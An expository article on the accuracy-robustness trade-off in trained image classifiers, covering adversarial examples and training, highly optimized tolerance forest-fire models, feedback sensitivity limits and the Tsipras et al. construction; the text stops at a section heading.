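# Accuracy, robustness and fragility in trained models: does optimizing for accuracy make models brittle?

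## Accuracy, robustness and the ways a trained model can fail

In machine learning, robustness is the degree to which a trained model stays accurate when its inputs change. An accurate model is not necessarily robust. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) trained a neural network that correctly read 99.2% of new handwritten digits. When they altered each test image with a simple attack that could change each pixel by at most 30% of the range from black to white, accuracy fell to 6.4%. Similar attacks work on photographs, often with changes too small for a person to see.

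One explanation for brittleness is optimization itself. Training rewards a model for using anything that helps under expected conditions, so the model may come to depend on those conditions. Highly optimized tolerance, a theory from the study of complex systems, is the general form of this idea. The other explanation is that brittle models come from too little data, the wrong data, too small a model, or a training objective with no term for robustness. If the first explanation is right, the more accurate of two models should usually be the more fragile, and better data should not fix this. If the second is right, some change of data or method should raise both accuracy and robustness.

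### What training for accuracy guarantees

Most classifiers come from empirical risk minimization (ERM), which means choosing the model with the lowest average loss on the training examples. Write *x* for an input, *y* for its correct label and θ for the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. The loss *L*(θ, *x*, *y*) measures how bad the model's output on *x* is. With *n* training examples, ERM solves

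$$\min_{\theta}\ \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} L(\theta, x_i, y_i).$$

The training examples already come with their labels, so getting them right is of no use in itself. What matters is the expected loss on new examples from the same source, a probability distribution D over inputs and labels. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, proves the simplest theorem that connects the two. Suppose training picks from a finite set H of classifiers and the *n* examples are independent draws from D. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ, the training error of every classifier in H lies within

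$$\sqrt{\frac{\log(2|H|)+\log(1/\delta)}{2n}}$$

of its true error. With 10,000 examples, a million candidate classifiers and 95% confidence, that comes to about three percentage points.

The proof shows why the guarantee is limited to the distribution D. For a single classifier fixed in advance, each training example is like a coin toss that lands on "error" at the classifier's true error rate, and a standard inequality limits how far the average of *n* tosses is likely to stray from that rate. Because training picks its classifier after seeing the data, the proof then adds up the chance of a misleading sample over all the candidates, so the bound depends on their number, |H|. Zhao notes that such counting is far too loose for modern networks, and sharper bounds exist, but they still assume that the coin's bias is the error rate under D. The theorem gives no information about the error rate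 under a different distribution.

Improving ERM cannot fix this without further assumptions. Zhao considers a region of inputs that never occurs in the training distribution but does occur in use. Two tasks could have opposite labels in that region and agree everywhere else. Their training data would look identical, so any learner would produce the same model for both and be wrong on one of them. The same problem affects carelessly trained and highly optimized models, so this kind of failure is not evidence against optimization.

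Standard accuracy, also called clean accuracy, is the share of unaltered test examples, drawn like the training data, that a model gets right. Most of the figures in this field come from four public image datasets:

- MNIST holds small greyscale images of handwritten digits, 28 by 28 pixels each.
- CIFAR-10 holds colour images of 32 by 32 pixels in ten classes, such as cats, ships and trucks.
- CIFAR-100 has images of the same size in a hundred classes, so each class has fewer examples.
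- ImageNet, in its usual form, is a collection of over a million photographs in 1,000 classes, which models typically take in at 224 by 224 pixels.

MNIST and CIFAR-10 are easy by current standards, and a result that holds only there deserves some suspicion.

### The worst input within reach

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly and deliberately so that the model errs. ERM gives such inputs practically no weight, because they almost never turn up in a random draw from D. To take them into account, one first has to fix which alterations count. This is the perturbation set, Δ, and Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, define the expected adversarial loss as

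$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\Big[\max_{\delta\in\Delta} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big].$$

The average still covers ordinary examples, but each is evaluated under its worst allowed alteration δ. Robust accuracy is the share of test examples that the model gets right under every alteration in Δ. Because Δ includes leaving the image unchanged, robust accuracy can never exceed standard accuracy.

Δ usually contains all changes no larger than ε, with size measured by a norm. For example, an attacker might alter a greyscale image of four pixels, with brightness from 0 to 1 and ε = 0.1. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any one pixel, so the attacker can shift all four by 0.1. The ℓ2 norm is Euclidean length, the square root of the summed squares of the changes, so the attacker can shift one pixel by 0.1 or all four by 0.05. The ℓ1 norm is the sum of the absolute changes, so the attacker can shift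 one pixel by 0.1 or all four by 0.025. The same ε therefore allows quite different changes under different norms, and the difference grows with the number of pixels.

That growth helps explain why tiny changes can have large effects. Suppose a model computes a weighted sum of the pixels and decides by its sign. An ℓ∞ attacker changes every pixel by ε in whichever direction moves the sum toward the wrong sign, and Zhao shows that the sum moves by ε times the total absolute weight. Each change is negligible, but hundreds or thousands of them add up because they all move the sum in the same direction.

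For ImageNet, a common limit is ε = 4/255 in the ℓ∞ norm, which is four steps on the 256-level scale that image files use. The limit has to stay well below the point where the task stops making sense. Mądry and colleagues point out that an attacker who can shift each pixel by more than half the range can turn any image uniformly grey. No norm is a good model of human perception. For example, moving a picture sideways by one pixel can be a large change in all three norms, even though the picture looks the same to a person.

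Nobody can try every alteration, so published robust accuracies are usually measured against a particular attack and are only upper bounds on the true robust accuracy. One of Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 networks scored 56.1% against a one-step attack, 50.0% against seven steps and 45.8% against twenty. Later attacks are stronger, but accuracies measured with them can still be too high. Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, list an ImageNet classifier that scores 46.5% under a hundred-step attack and 42.2% under AutoAttack, a standard battery of attacks.

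### Training against an attacker

Adversarial training replaces the ordinary loss with the worst-case one. It alternates between two jobs.

The inner problem is to find a change to each training image that raises the model's loss. Mądry and colleagues use projected gradient descent (PGD), which starts from a random point within the allowed range, computes which way to change each pixel to raise the loss, and moves every pixel a small step that way. If a step goes outside the allowed range, the method moves the result back to the edge. For CIFAR-10, they took seven steps of two brightness levels each and limited the total change in any pixel to eight levels. The one-step attack on the digits is a cruder version of this search.

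The outer job is an ordinary weight update on the altered images with their original labels. Danskin's theorem, from optimization theory, implies that for smooth functions an exact solution of the inner job gives a direction that lowers the worst-case loss. Neural networks do not quite meet the theorem's conditions and the inner search is only approximate, but the loss still fell steadily in the experiments.

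On MNIST the method worked well, with 98.8% accuracy on clean images and 89.3% under the strongest attack tried. On CIFAR-10 the network reached 87.3% on clean images and 45.8% under attack, whereas ordinary training of the same architecture gave 95.2% on clean images. This drop of about eight points is the kind of result people mean when they speak of a trade-off between accuracy and robustness.

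### Attacks, corruptions and shifts

Discussions of brittle models often conflate three causes of failure. Adversarial perturbations are the worst-case changes to an input within a small set of allowed changes. Common corruptions are undirected changes such as noise, blur or fog. Distribution shift is any difference between a model's training data and the data it is used on, such as photographs from another camera or patients from another hospital. Corruptions are strictly speaking a shift too, but an artificial one that researchers produce by processing existing test images.

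*Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) distinguishes corruption robustness, a model's average accuracy over a range of corruptions weighted by how often they occur, from adversarial robustness, its accuracy under the worst-case attack. The paper's benchmark, ImageNet-C, applies 15 types of corruption at five levels of severity to the ImageNet validation images.

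The weighted-sum model shows how much the average and worst cases can differ. If random noise shifts each pixel up or down by ε, most of the shifts cancel, whereas an attacker can choose shifts that all add up. With equal weights on *n* pixels, the attacker can move the sum √*n* times as far as the noise typically does. That factor is 28 for an MNIST image and nearly 390 for an ImageNet input, which has roughly 150,000 colour values. Real networks are not weighted sums, but the arithmetic makes it unsurprising that a model can tolerate heavy noise and still fail under a faint attack.

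Robustness to artificial changes is also a poor predictor of robustness to new photographs. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) tested 204 ImageNet models under 213 conditions, including ImageNetV2, a set of new photographs from an earlier project to reproduce the ImageNet test set. It measured robustness as how far a model's accuracy on a changed test set exceeded what its standard accuracy would predict. Across the models with special training or extra data, robustness on ImageNetV2 had a correlation of 0.24 with robustness to corrupted images and almost no correlation (−0.05) with robustness to attack.

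In *Beyond Accuracy*, a larger comparison covering 326 models, Hesse, Bağcı and colleagues (2025) found that pre-training on a bigger version of ImageNet improved accuracy and corruption robustness but, in transformers, one of the two main families of image model, lowered adversarial robustness. They also report that adversarial training helps on images from other domains, such as sketches and silhouettes, which seems to contradict the near-zero correlation that Taori and colleagues found. Part of the difference must be that silhouettes and new photographs are very different tests, and part may be the scoring. Hesse and colleagues divide accuracy on the changed images by standard accuracy, which adversarial training lowers, so the ratio can improve without the model getting more of the changed images right.

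A claim that some model is "robust" is therefore incomplete until one knows to what, and by which measure.

### What "trade-off" can mean

The word "trade-off" is also ambiguous. In its strongest sense, it means that no classifier for a task can be both accurate and robust. Tsipras and colleagues constructed a task for which this is provably true, even with unlimited data, because the conflict is in the data distribution itself. Their theorem covers every classifier, so a more flexible model can't avoid the conflict, although Morris, Murray and Stinson (2026), in *On the tradeoff between robustness and geometric accuracy in adversarial training*, describe it as a result about linear classifiers. Other results of this type are milder. *Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures* (2026) proves that, except in one special case, adversarial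 training of a simplified transformer lowers standard accuracy by a fixed amount, however much data there is. These results don't establish whether photographs resemble the constructed tasks.

A weaker claim is that an accurate and robust classifier exists but cannot be obtained with the available data or model. Morris and colleagues make the theoretical case by comparing the best possible standard classifier with the one that has the lowest worst-case error. They allow both to draw any boundary between two classes and assume unlimited, well-behaved data. The two boundaries then lie within a constant times √ε of each other, or a constant times ε if the standard boundary is smooth, so the accuracy lost by requiring robustness vanishes as ε shrinks. This is consistent with the result of Tsipras and colleagues, who fix an ε large enough to reverse the most useful features of their task.

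With finite data, the guarantee of Morris and colleagues requires about ε^(−Cd) examples, where *d* is the number of input dimensions and *C* is between 1.5 and 3. For ε = 0.1 and only ten dimensions, that is at least 10^15 examples. Their theorem shows that this many examples are sufficient, not that they are necessary, and it ignores the structure in real images. Still, a robust classifier could plausibly exist but require far more data than anyone could collect.

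A model can also be too small to learn robustness. When Mądry and colleagues trained small networks against a strong attack, the networks ended up assigning every image to the same class, although ordinary training of the same networks gave accurate classifiers. They explain that a robust decision boundary has to avoid a whole box around each training image, which can require a far more complicated boundary than separating the images themselves. Enlarging the networks helped. Even with ordinary training, it raised both standard accuracy and resistance to one-step attacks, which counts somewhat against the view that accuracy makes models fragile.

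The weakest claim is that the data and model are sufficient for robustness, but current training methods fail to find the robust solution. This certainly happens. Mądry and colleagues trained networks on one-step attacks with a large ε. These networks learned to handle those attacks but had no resistance to PGD, while the same architecture became robust when trained on PGD. Someone who tried only the one-step method might have concluded that robustness was impossible.

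The eight-point drop on CIFAR-10 is compatible with all three claims, so it cannot distinguish between them alone. Interventions are more informative. *Sparse Fine-Tuning for Parameter-Efficient Adversarial Training* (2026) cites methods that use additional unlabelled images to achieve better combinations of accuracy and robustness than earlier methods did. If more data can do that, the earlier combinations were not the best the task allows, although the task may still limit how much further they can improve.

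## An optimized forest and a feedback loop: where the theory comes from

The idea that optimization itself makes systems fragile goes back to two pieces of work involving the control theorist John Doyle. One is a model of a forest whose planner wants to lose as little timber as possible to fire, and the other is a theorem about feedback loops. They support different claims, only some of which could apply to a trained model.

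### The forest

Carlson and Doyle's *Highly Optimized Tolerance* represents a forest as a 32 by 32 grid of sites, each either empty or holding one tree. A single spark lands on the grid. Nothing happens if it hits an empty site, but if it hits a tree, the fire spreads between horizontal and vertical neighbours until the whole connected cluster has burnt. The planner doesn't know where the spark will land but knows the probability of a spark at every site. In the main example, most sparks fall near the upper left corner.

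The planner wants to maximize the yield, which is the average density of trees left after the fire:

$$Y = \rho - \langle f \rangle$$

Here ρ is the share of sites with trees and ⟨*f*⟩ is the average share of the grid that burns. Planting more trees raises ρ but also joins clusters, so each fire destroys more.

If the trees stand at random, one cluster stretches across the entire forest once the density exceeds a critical value, about 0.59 on a large grid. The yield of a random forest peaks at this density, so at most about 59% of a large grid still has trees after a fire. At higher densities the yield falls toward zero, because almost any spark burns almost everything.

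A planner can do much better by choosing which sites to leave empty. In one version of the model, the planner fills the grid and then cuts straight firebreaks through it. In another, the planner starts with an empty grid and adds trees one at a time, always at the site that gives the highest expected yield. This procedure examines a tiny fraction of the possible layouts, but it reaches yields above 0.9, with no collapse at the critical density. It produces compact cells of trees separated by firebreaks, and the cells are smaller where sparks are more common.

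Carlson and Doyle call such layouts highly optimized tolerance (HOT) states and give them four features:

- a high yield that is robust to the uncertainty the planner designed for
- extreme sensitivity to design flaws and unanticipated disturbances
- a specialized structure that would almost never arise by chance
- a power-law distribution of fire sizes, which makes huge fires much more common than a bell curve would

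The power law first drew physicists' interest, but it is weak evidence for the theory because random forests at the critical density also produce one, and variants of the HOT model give different exponents. *Optimal design, robustness, and risk aversion* (Newman, Girvan and Farmer, 2002) derives an exponent of 3/2 for the cumulative distribution in two dimensions, whereas the exponent for real forest fires is about 1/2. *Highly Optimized Tolerance and Power Laws in Dense and Sparse Resource Regimes* (Manning, Carlson and Doyle) shows that a version with scarcer firebreaks gives 1/2. For trained models, the first two features matter most.

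The optimized forest is sensitive to where sparks land and to gaps in its firebreaks. If the planner prepared for sparks with a Gaussian distribution but they fall uniformly, the probability of a fire becomes proportional to its size, so large fires become more likely than small ones. In a random forest, the distribution of fire sizes doesn't depend on where the sparks land. A single tree growing in a firebreak lets fire spread to the next cell, while small changes to a random forest don't affect its typical fires.

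### Eight cells on a strip

The trade-off is easiest to see in one dimension, a setting that Manning and colleagues also analyse. Suppose a strip of 100 trees has enough firebreaks to divide it into eight cells, and the firebreaks take up no width. Ninety percent of sparks fall in the left half and 10% in the right, evenly within each half. Each spark burns the whole cell it lands in.

If the planner puts *k* cells in the left half and 8 − *k* in the right, the cells hold 50/*k* and 50/(8 − *k*) trees, and the expected loss is

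$$0.9\cdot\frac{50}{k} + 0.1\cdot\frac{50}{8-k}.$$

This is lowest when *k*/(8 − *k*) equals the square root of 0.9/0.1, which is 3, so the best layout has six cells on the left and two on the right. Manning and colleagues give the general rule that cell length should be inversely proportional to the square root of the local spark density. Here sparks are nine times as dense on the left, so the cells there should be a third as long as those on the right.

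| Cells left and right | Average loss, 90% of sparks on the left | Average loss, 90% of sparks on the right | Largest possible fire |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 and 2 | 10.0 | 23.3 | 25.0 |
| 5 and 3 | 10.7 | 16.0 | 16.7 |
| 4 and 4 | 12.5 | 12.5 | 12.5 |

Compared with equal cells, the optimized 6-and-2 layout loses 2.5 fewer trees per spark if the forecast is right and nearly eleven more if the pattern reverses. It still loses fewer trees when the forecast is somewhat wrong, as long as more than 75% of sparks land in the left half.

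The last column shows the most damage that an arsonist who knew the layout could do, which corresponds to the worst-case loss in adversarial training. Equal cells minimize this damage, since eight cells cannot all be smaller than 12.5 trees.

The optimized strip withstands a gap in its firebreaks at least as well as the strip with equal cells, and usually better. When one firebreak fails under the expected sparks, the optimized strip's loss rises from 10 trees to between 12.5 and 14.2, while the equal-cell strip's loss rises from 12.5 to between 13.1 and 18.1. Any forest that relies on firebreaks is vulnerable to gaps. In this example, optimization increases only the vulnerability to moved sparks, which comes from fitting the firebreaks to a forecast.

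### How the forest resembles a trained model

Carlson and Doyle suggest that the planner might get the spark probabilities from the history of past fires. Suppose the record contains *n* sparks, at places *x*₁ to *x*ₙ, and write *c*_θ(*x*) for the number of trees that burn when a spark hits *x* under layout θ. A planner with a fixed number of trees would then solve

$$\min_{\theta}\ \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} c_\theta(x_i).$$

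This is empirical risk minimization (ERM), with past sparks as training examples, firebreak positions as parameters and burnt trees as the loss. In both problems, cases that are rare in the data have little effect on the average loss, so the optimizer reduces protection against them whenever doing so lowers the loss from common cases. A change in where sparks land corresponds to distribution shift.

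The forest also differs from a trained model in important ways. A firebreak protects only the cells next to it, but what a model learns from common examples may also help with rare ones. For example, the outline of a cat is useful in both sharp and blurred photographs. The planner also has a fixed number of firebreaks, and it isn't obvious what is similarly limited in a large neural network. If nothing is, the model doesn't have to do worse on one kind of input to do better on another.

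The planner in the basic model also knows the true spark probabilities, while a learner has only a sample. Zhou, Carlson and Doyle (2002), in *Mutation, specialization, and hypersensitivity in highly optimized tolerance*, simulated a similar difference. They started with 1,000 random forests on 16 by 16 grids and let them reproduce, mutate and compete for space. Half were "tortoises", whose fitness was their expected yield over the full distribution of sparks. The other half were "hares", whose fitness in each generation was their yield after a single random spark. Any forest whose yield fell below 0.4 died, but the simulation always kept the 50 best of each type.

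The hares evolved dense forests with firebreaks only in the corner where sparks were common. The tortoises gave up some density for a firebreak across the opposite corner, where sparks were rare. The hares usually crowded out the tortoises until a spark there killed all but the protected few, and the tortoises survived because of their firebreak.

The hares failed because each round of selection sampled too little of the distribution of sparks, which stayed the same throughout. Measured by long-run yield, the tortoises were better optimized than the hares, and they were also more robust. A similar failure in a trained model would support the explanation that models are brittle because they have too little data.

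Zhou and colleagues also describe a variant with separate habitats, which is closer to a real shift. Forests in a habitat with uniform sparks evolved a roughly even grid of firebreaks. These generalist forests were safe when they migrated to a habitat with uneven sparks, but yielded less there than the local specialists. After a rare spark wiped out the specialists, the generalists took over and in time became specialists themselves.

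### A planner who fears large fires

Newman and colleagues accept that HOT forests are fragile but argue that maximizing average yield is a questionable goal even when the forecast is right and the firebreaks have no gaps. Because of the power law, the optimal forest still suffers a disastrous fire every so often. They therefore replace the yield with a risk-averse utility function,

$$u(s) = \frac{(1-s)^{\alpha}}{\alpha},$$

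where *s* is the share of the forest that burns. With α = 1, this is ordinary yield maximization. Lower values of α penalize large fires more heavily, and with α below zero the loss of the whole forest is infinitely bad. They call the resulting design COLD, for "constrained optimization with limited deviations".

The protection lowered the mean yield only slightly on a 128 by 128 grid, from 0.904 to 0.900 with α = −3 and to 0.888 with α = −5. Large fires became much rarer, and fires that destroy everything disappeared. Newman and colleagues caution that the loss of yield could be larger in other models.

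They also conjecture, but don't test, that COLD forests cope better with moved sparks and gaps because their largest cells are smaller. The strip supports this for moved sparks. With α = −5, the best layout has five cells on the left and three on the right. It loses 0.7 more trees per spark under the forecast, but 7.3 fewer if the sparks reverse.

This seriously qualifies the claim that optimization causes fragility. HOT and COLD forests are equally optimized, but for different objectives. Much of the danger in the HOT forest comes from maximizing an average, and ERM also optimizes an average. Adversarial training changes the objective, as COLD does, but it also adds inputs from outside the forecast. COLD only gives more weight to bad outcomes that the forecast already includes.

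### What a feedback loop has to give up

A stronger claim about fragility comes from control theory. A feedback system measures its own output and uses the measurement to correct it, as a thermostat does with the temperature of a room. Csete and Doyle (2002), in *Reverse Engineering of Biological Complexity*, describe how much of an outside disturbance reaches the output by a sensitivity *S*. For a constant disturbance,

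$$S = \frac{1}{1-F},$$

where *F* is the feedback gain, the factor by which a signal changes on one trip around the loop. With *F* = −9, the loop removes nine tenths of the disturbance. With *F* = 0.5, it doubles the disturbance.

Real loops take time to react, so a correction can arrive late and push in the wrong direction. The sensitivity therefore depends on the frequency ω of the disturbance, and *S*(ω) is the size of the resulting movement in the output divided by the size of the disturbance. Csete and Doyle state that

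$$\int_0^\infty \log |S(\omega)|\, d\omega = 0.$$

The logarithm is negative at frequencies where the loop suppresses disturbances and positive where it amplifies them. The negative and positive areas must cancel, which is why they speak of a "conservation of fragility". A loop that reduces disturbances to a tenth of their size over one band of frequencies must amplify them elsewhere, for example by doubling them over a band 3.3 times as wide. In their example, a higher gain makes the loop correct itself faster but also makes the output oscillate.

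The same loop could instead amplify disturbances by 26% over a band ten times as wide, which may be harmless if few disturbances occur at those frequencies. Csete and Doyle say that good control design puts the fragility where it is tolerable and where uncertainty is relatively small. The law conserves an integral that weights all frequencies equally, so the damage a system suffers in practice can still fall a great deal.

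Csete and Doyle call the result quite general and mention relatively rare cases in which the integral is greater than zero, which is worse. The textbook version, Bode's sensitivity integral, has narrower conditions. The system must be linear, the closed loop must be stable, and the gain around the loop must fall off faster than 1/ω at high frequencies. If part of the loop is unstable on its own, the integral is positive.

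This theorem does not apply to a fixed image classifier. The label it outputs has no effect on the input image, so there is no feedback loop. Showing that classifiers also conserve fragility would require a different argument or measurements.

Such an argument might resemble the one for the forest. Newman and colleagues use the fact that adding up 1/(cell size) over every tree gives the number of cells. On the strip, the two halves contribute 6 and 2, or 4 and 4, but always 8 together, so smaller cells in one half mean larger cells in the other. The total is conserved only while the number of firebreaks is fixed. With twelve cells instead of eight, the planner could make the cells smaller in both halves. In a feedback loop, by contrast, a more complex controller can soften the constraint but not remove it. If trained models conserve anything, the forest seems the better analogy, and more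 data or a larger model might then relieve the conflict.

### From forests to trained models

Researchers have applied HOT to the Internet, power grids, wildfires and biological networks. The application closest to a system that learns is Stromberg and Carlson's simulated immune system, which adapts to the infections it has encountered. It declines with age as a natural consequence of that adaptation, rather than because of defects in particular cells.

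No published work seems to apply HOT itself to a trained machine-learning model. Frank (2023), in *Robustness and complexity*, connects Doyle's ideas about robust systems with the densely connected wiring of neural networks, but it is mainly about biology and a different mechanism. When a system reliably corrects its components' errors, there is less pressure on the components to be good, so they can decay. *A Geometric Probe of the Accuracy-Robustness Trade-off* (2026) sounds much more like HOT. It claims that optimizing a neural network for accuracy "inevitably erects steep walls" in the loss along added dimensions, which leaves the network sensitive to inputs away from the data.

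Carlson and Doyle, the founders of HOT, present specialized structure and robust-yet-fragile behaviour as inevitably intertwined in complex systems in *Complexity and robustness* (2002). But they had also written that their forest model is "emphatically not meant to realistically represent any specific system". Comparing trained models to HOT systems also assumes that trained models are brittle, which is open to doubt. Lohn (2020), in *Estimating the Brittleness of AI*, defines a brittle system as one that works well within some bounds and poorly outside them, and argues that it isn't certain that deep neural networks do either. The comparison is therefore an analogy that needs testing case by case.

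### Four tests

If trained models are fragile for the reason that HOT forests are, four things should be true of them.

1. Cause: less optimized systems are less fragile. In the theory, optimization is the only difference between a HOT forest and a random one. As *Power laws and Self-Organized Criticality in Theory and Nature* (2013) notes, the model reduces to ordinary random percolation without it. For trained models, this means comparing less accurate models with more accurate ones. The comparison should include how well each does under the new conditions as well as how far it falls. A strip with no firebreaks loses all 100 trees wherever the spark lands, so it is perfectly insensitive to moved sparks and also useless.

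2. Selectivity: the system withstands what it was optimized for and fails on other disturbances. This follows from the first two HOT features. Alderson and Doyle (2010), in *Contrasting Views of Complexity and Their Implications For Network-Centric Infrastructures*, build the set of perturbations into their definition of robustness. A model that does badly on everything fails this test, because nothing suggests that it has specialized.

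3. Price: robustness costs performance under expected conditions. If a layout has the highest possible yield, no other layout can have a higher one, so extra protection can only keep the yield the same or lower it. Carlson and Doyle accordingly describe backing off from the peak yield as a common engineering strategy. The argument applies only at a true optimum, so if some change makes a model both more robust and more accurate, its earlier fragility wasn't the price of its accuracy.

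4. Conservation: robustness gained in one place is lost in another. This is a separate claim from the third, since a model could give up some accuracy and become more robust to every kind of disturbance. It is a theorem for certain feedback loops and simple arithmetic for a fixed number of firebreaks. For classifiers it is only a hypothesis, and a fair test has to hold the model's size and training data fixed.

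## A classification task in which accuracy and robustness must conflict

To show that robustness can require giving up accuracy, we need a task in which every highly accurate classifier is fragile. Tsipras and colleagues constructed one that is simple enough to work through by hand.

### One strong feature and 900 faint ones

The task has two equally common classes, *y* = +1 and *y* = −1. Each input is a list of *d* + 1 numbers, called features:

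$$x_1 = \begin{cases} +y & \text{with probability } p\\ -y & \text{with probability } 1-p \end{cases} \qquad x_2,\dots,x_{d+1} \sim \mathcal{N}(\eta y,\,1)$$

The first feature strongly predicts the class but is sometimes wrong. The others are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation 1 and a mean shifted slightly toward the correct class.

Suppose *p* = 0.95, *d* = 900 and η = 0.1. The sign of a single faint feature matches the label only 54% of the time. Averaging all 900 faint features leaves the mean at 0.1 but cuts the standard deviation from 1 to 1/30, which puts the mean three standard deviations on the correct side of zero. A classifier that uses the sign of this average is right 99.87% of the time.

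If an attacker can change every feature by up to ε = 0.2, they can shift all 900 faint features toward the wrong class. The shift is a fifth of a faint feature's standard deviation, so it is hard to detect in any one of them. But it moves their mean from 0.1 on the correct side to 0.1 on the wrong side, and the averaging classifier's accuracy drops to 0.13%. The strong feature is always +1 or −1, so a change of 0.2 cannot reverse its sign, and a classifier that uses it alone is 95% accurate with or without the attack.

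The faint features predict the label, but a small allowed perturbation can reverse them, so they are called non-robust features. The Bayes classifier, which is the most accurate classifier possible, combines evidence from the strong feature and the faint ones. For comparison, the table also includes random noise that moves each feature up or down by 0.2 and a fault that always reverses the strong feature.

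| Classifier | Unaltered inputs | Random noise of 0.2 | Attack with ε = 0.2 | Strong feature reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of the faint features | 99.87% | 99.84% | 0.13% | 99.87% |
| Strong feature alone | 95% | 95% | 95% | 5% |
| Bayes classifier | 99.95% | 99.94% | under 1% | 99.4% |

The more faint features there are, the weaker the attack can be. With 150,000 of them, about as many as an ImageNet input has colour values, the average would be just as accurate with a much smaller η, and an attack with an ε of about 0.015 would defeat it.

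### The cap on robust accuracy

The first theorem says that if a classifier has standard accuracy of at least 1 − δ on this task, its robust accuracy is at most

$$\frac{p}{1-p}\,\delta$$

against any attacker with ε ≥ 2η. For *p* = 0.95, the cap is 19δ. A classifier with 99% standard accuracy can therefore have at most 19% robust accuracy, and one with 96% at most 76%. At 95% the cap is also 95%, which the strong feature alone achieves.

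The proof needs only one attack, which moves every faint feature by 2η toward the wrong class. Afterwards, the faint features have exactly the distribution that they would have in the other class. Let *a* be the classifier's error rate on unaltered inputs whose strong feature is right, and *b* its error rate on those whose strong feature is wrong, both averaged over the two classes. Its standard error is then

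$$pa + (1-p)b \le \delta.$$

Suppose the attacker alters an input with label +1 whose strong feature is right. The strong feature still indicates +1, but the faint features now indicate −1. Statistically, this is the same as an unaltered input with label −1 whose strong feature is wrong. The classifier outputs −1 for such inputs except when it errs, so it gets the attacked input right with probability *b*. By the same reasoning, an attacked input whose strong feature is wrong looks like an ordinary member of the other class, and the classifier gets it right with probability *a*. Accuracy under this attack is therefore

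$$pb + (1-p)a.$$

Multiplying the standard error by *p*/(1 − *p*) gives *pb* + *p*²*a*/(1 − *p*). Since *p* is at least one half, the result is at least as large as the accuracy under attack, which proves the cap.

The strong feature is misleading on 5% of inputs, so a classifier that is right 99% of the time can be wrong on at most a fifth of those. On the other four fifths, it must follow the faint features rather than the strong one. The attack makes 95% of inputs look like inputs with a misleading strong feature, and the classifier can be right on at most a fifth of them, which gives the figure of 19%.

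In the forest, the trade-off came from having a limited number of firebreaks. Here it arises because a classifier, however large, can give only one answer when the strong and faint features disagree. Following the faint features gives the correct answer on unaltered inputs, but under attack the strong feature is usually the one that gives the correct answer.

More data doesn't help either. With unlimited data, a learner that maximizes standard accuracy would arrive at the Bayes classifier, whose robust accuracy is under 1%.

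### Which classifier training picks

A second theorem establishes which classifier training will produce, which the cap does not determine. It applies to a soft-margin support vector machine, a linear classifier whose loss penalizes wrong answers and also correct answers that are too close to the boundary. The theorem assumes that *p* is at most 0.975 and η is at least 4/√*d*, so with η = 0.1 the example would need 1,600 faint features instead of 900. Minimizing the ordinary expected loss then produces a classifier with over 99% standard accuracy and under 1% robust accuracy against ε ≥ 2η. Minimizing the adversarial loss produces one whose standard and robust accuracy are both *p*.

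The faint features are interchangeable, so the best solution weights them equally and they act as one combined feature. A classifier that gave this combined feature less weight than the strong one would have a large loss whenever the strong feature was wrong. It would have a lower overall loss if it ignored the strong feature completely. But an attack changes the average contribution of each faint feature from η to η − ε, which is negative, so any weight on these features raises the loss. Adversarial training therefore puts all the weight on the strong feature.

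Tsipras and colleagues looked for the same pattern in a linear classifier that distinguishes handwritten fives from sevens. Ordinary training gave weight even to pixels very weakly correlated with the label, whereas adversarial training gave no weight to pixels below a certain correlation. On the training images, adversarial training lowered clean accuracy from 98.4% to 94.1% and raised accuracy under attack from 13.7% to 76.1%. The test results show a similar gain in robustness, but at least one figure must be wrong, because the robust classifier's reported clean accuracy (70.1%) is lower than its reported accuracy under attack (74.7%).

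They then trained a classifier in the ordinary way, using only the pixels most correlated with the label. Adding less correlated pixels raised standard accuracy and lowered robustness. With few enough pixels, this classifier was more robust than the adversarially trained one.

### Small and large training sets

The theorems assume full knowledge of the distribution. To see what happens with limited data, Tsipras and colleagues trained neural networks on different amounts of MNIST, CIFAR-10 and a simplified ImageNet. With few examples, adversarial training improved standard accuracy, most clearly on MNIST. The benefit shrank as the training set grew, and eventually adversarial training lowered standard accuracy.

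With the full CIFAR-10 training set, standard accuracy was 92.2% after ordinary training. Adversarial training lowered it to 89.6% with ε = 2/255, 86.5% with 4/255 and 79.6% with 8/255. On MNIST, adversarial training with ε = 0.3 lowered standard accuracy from 99.3% to 97.4%, but training against much weaker attacks did not lower it.

Their explanation is that attacked copies of the images act as extra training data. The copies keep the model from relying on chance patterns when examples are scarce. With plentiful examples, an ordinary model can learn which faint patterns are real, and adversarial training prevents the model from using them. Theoretical results give some support to both parts of this explanation. *Precise Tradeoffs in Adversarial Training for Linear Regression* (2020) finds that, with fewer examples than parameters, training against a stronger attacker reduces error on unattacked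 inputs. *The Curious Case of Adversarially Robust Models* (2020) cites a proof that more data can widen the gap between robust and ordinary models in performance on unattacked inputs.

The experiments are open to dispute. Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Training Can Hurt Generalization*, attribute the drop in standard accuracy on MNIST to training that had not converged. With different starting weights, they found no drop at the same level of robustness. On CIFAR-10 they did find one, but it shrank as the training set grew from a fortieth of the data to all of it. With a five-hundredth of the data, about 100 images, adversarial training could slightly improve standard accuracy. The two sets of CIFAR-10 results may be compatible if, as the training set grows, adversarial training first helps standard accuracy, then hurts it, and then hurts it less.

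A shrinking gap would matter because the gap doesn't shrink with more data in the task of Tsipras and colleagues. It does shrink in a different task that Raghunathan and colleagues constructed. The correct function in that task is a staircase, flat around each whole number, and nearly all the data lie exactly on whole numbers. A straight line fits those points well but is wrong just beside them. With 40 examples, ordinary training finds the line, while robust training fits the few steps in the data and extrapolates badly, which lowers its standard accuracy. With enough examples, robust training finds the whole staircase and becomes the more accurate of the two.

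Adversarial training does not always help when data are scarce. In experiments reported in *Why adversarial training can hurt robust accuracy* (2022), it could reduce even accuracy under attack when models were trained on 20 or 50 images, although it helped with larger samples.

### The four tests

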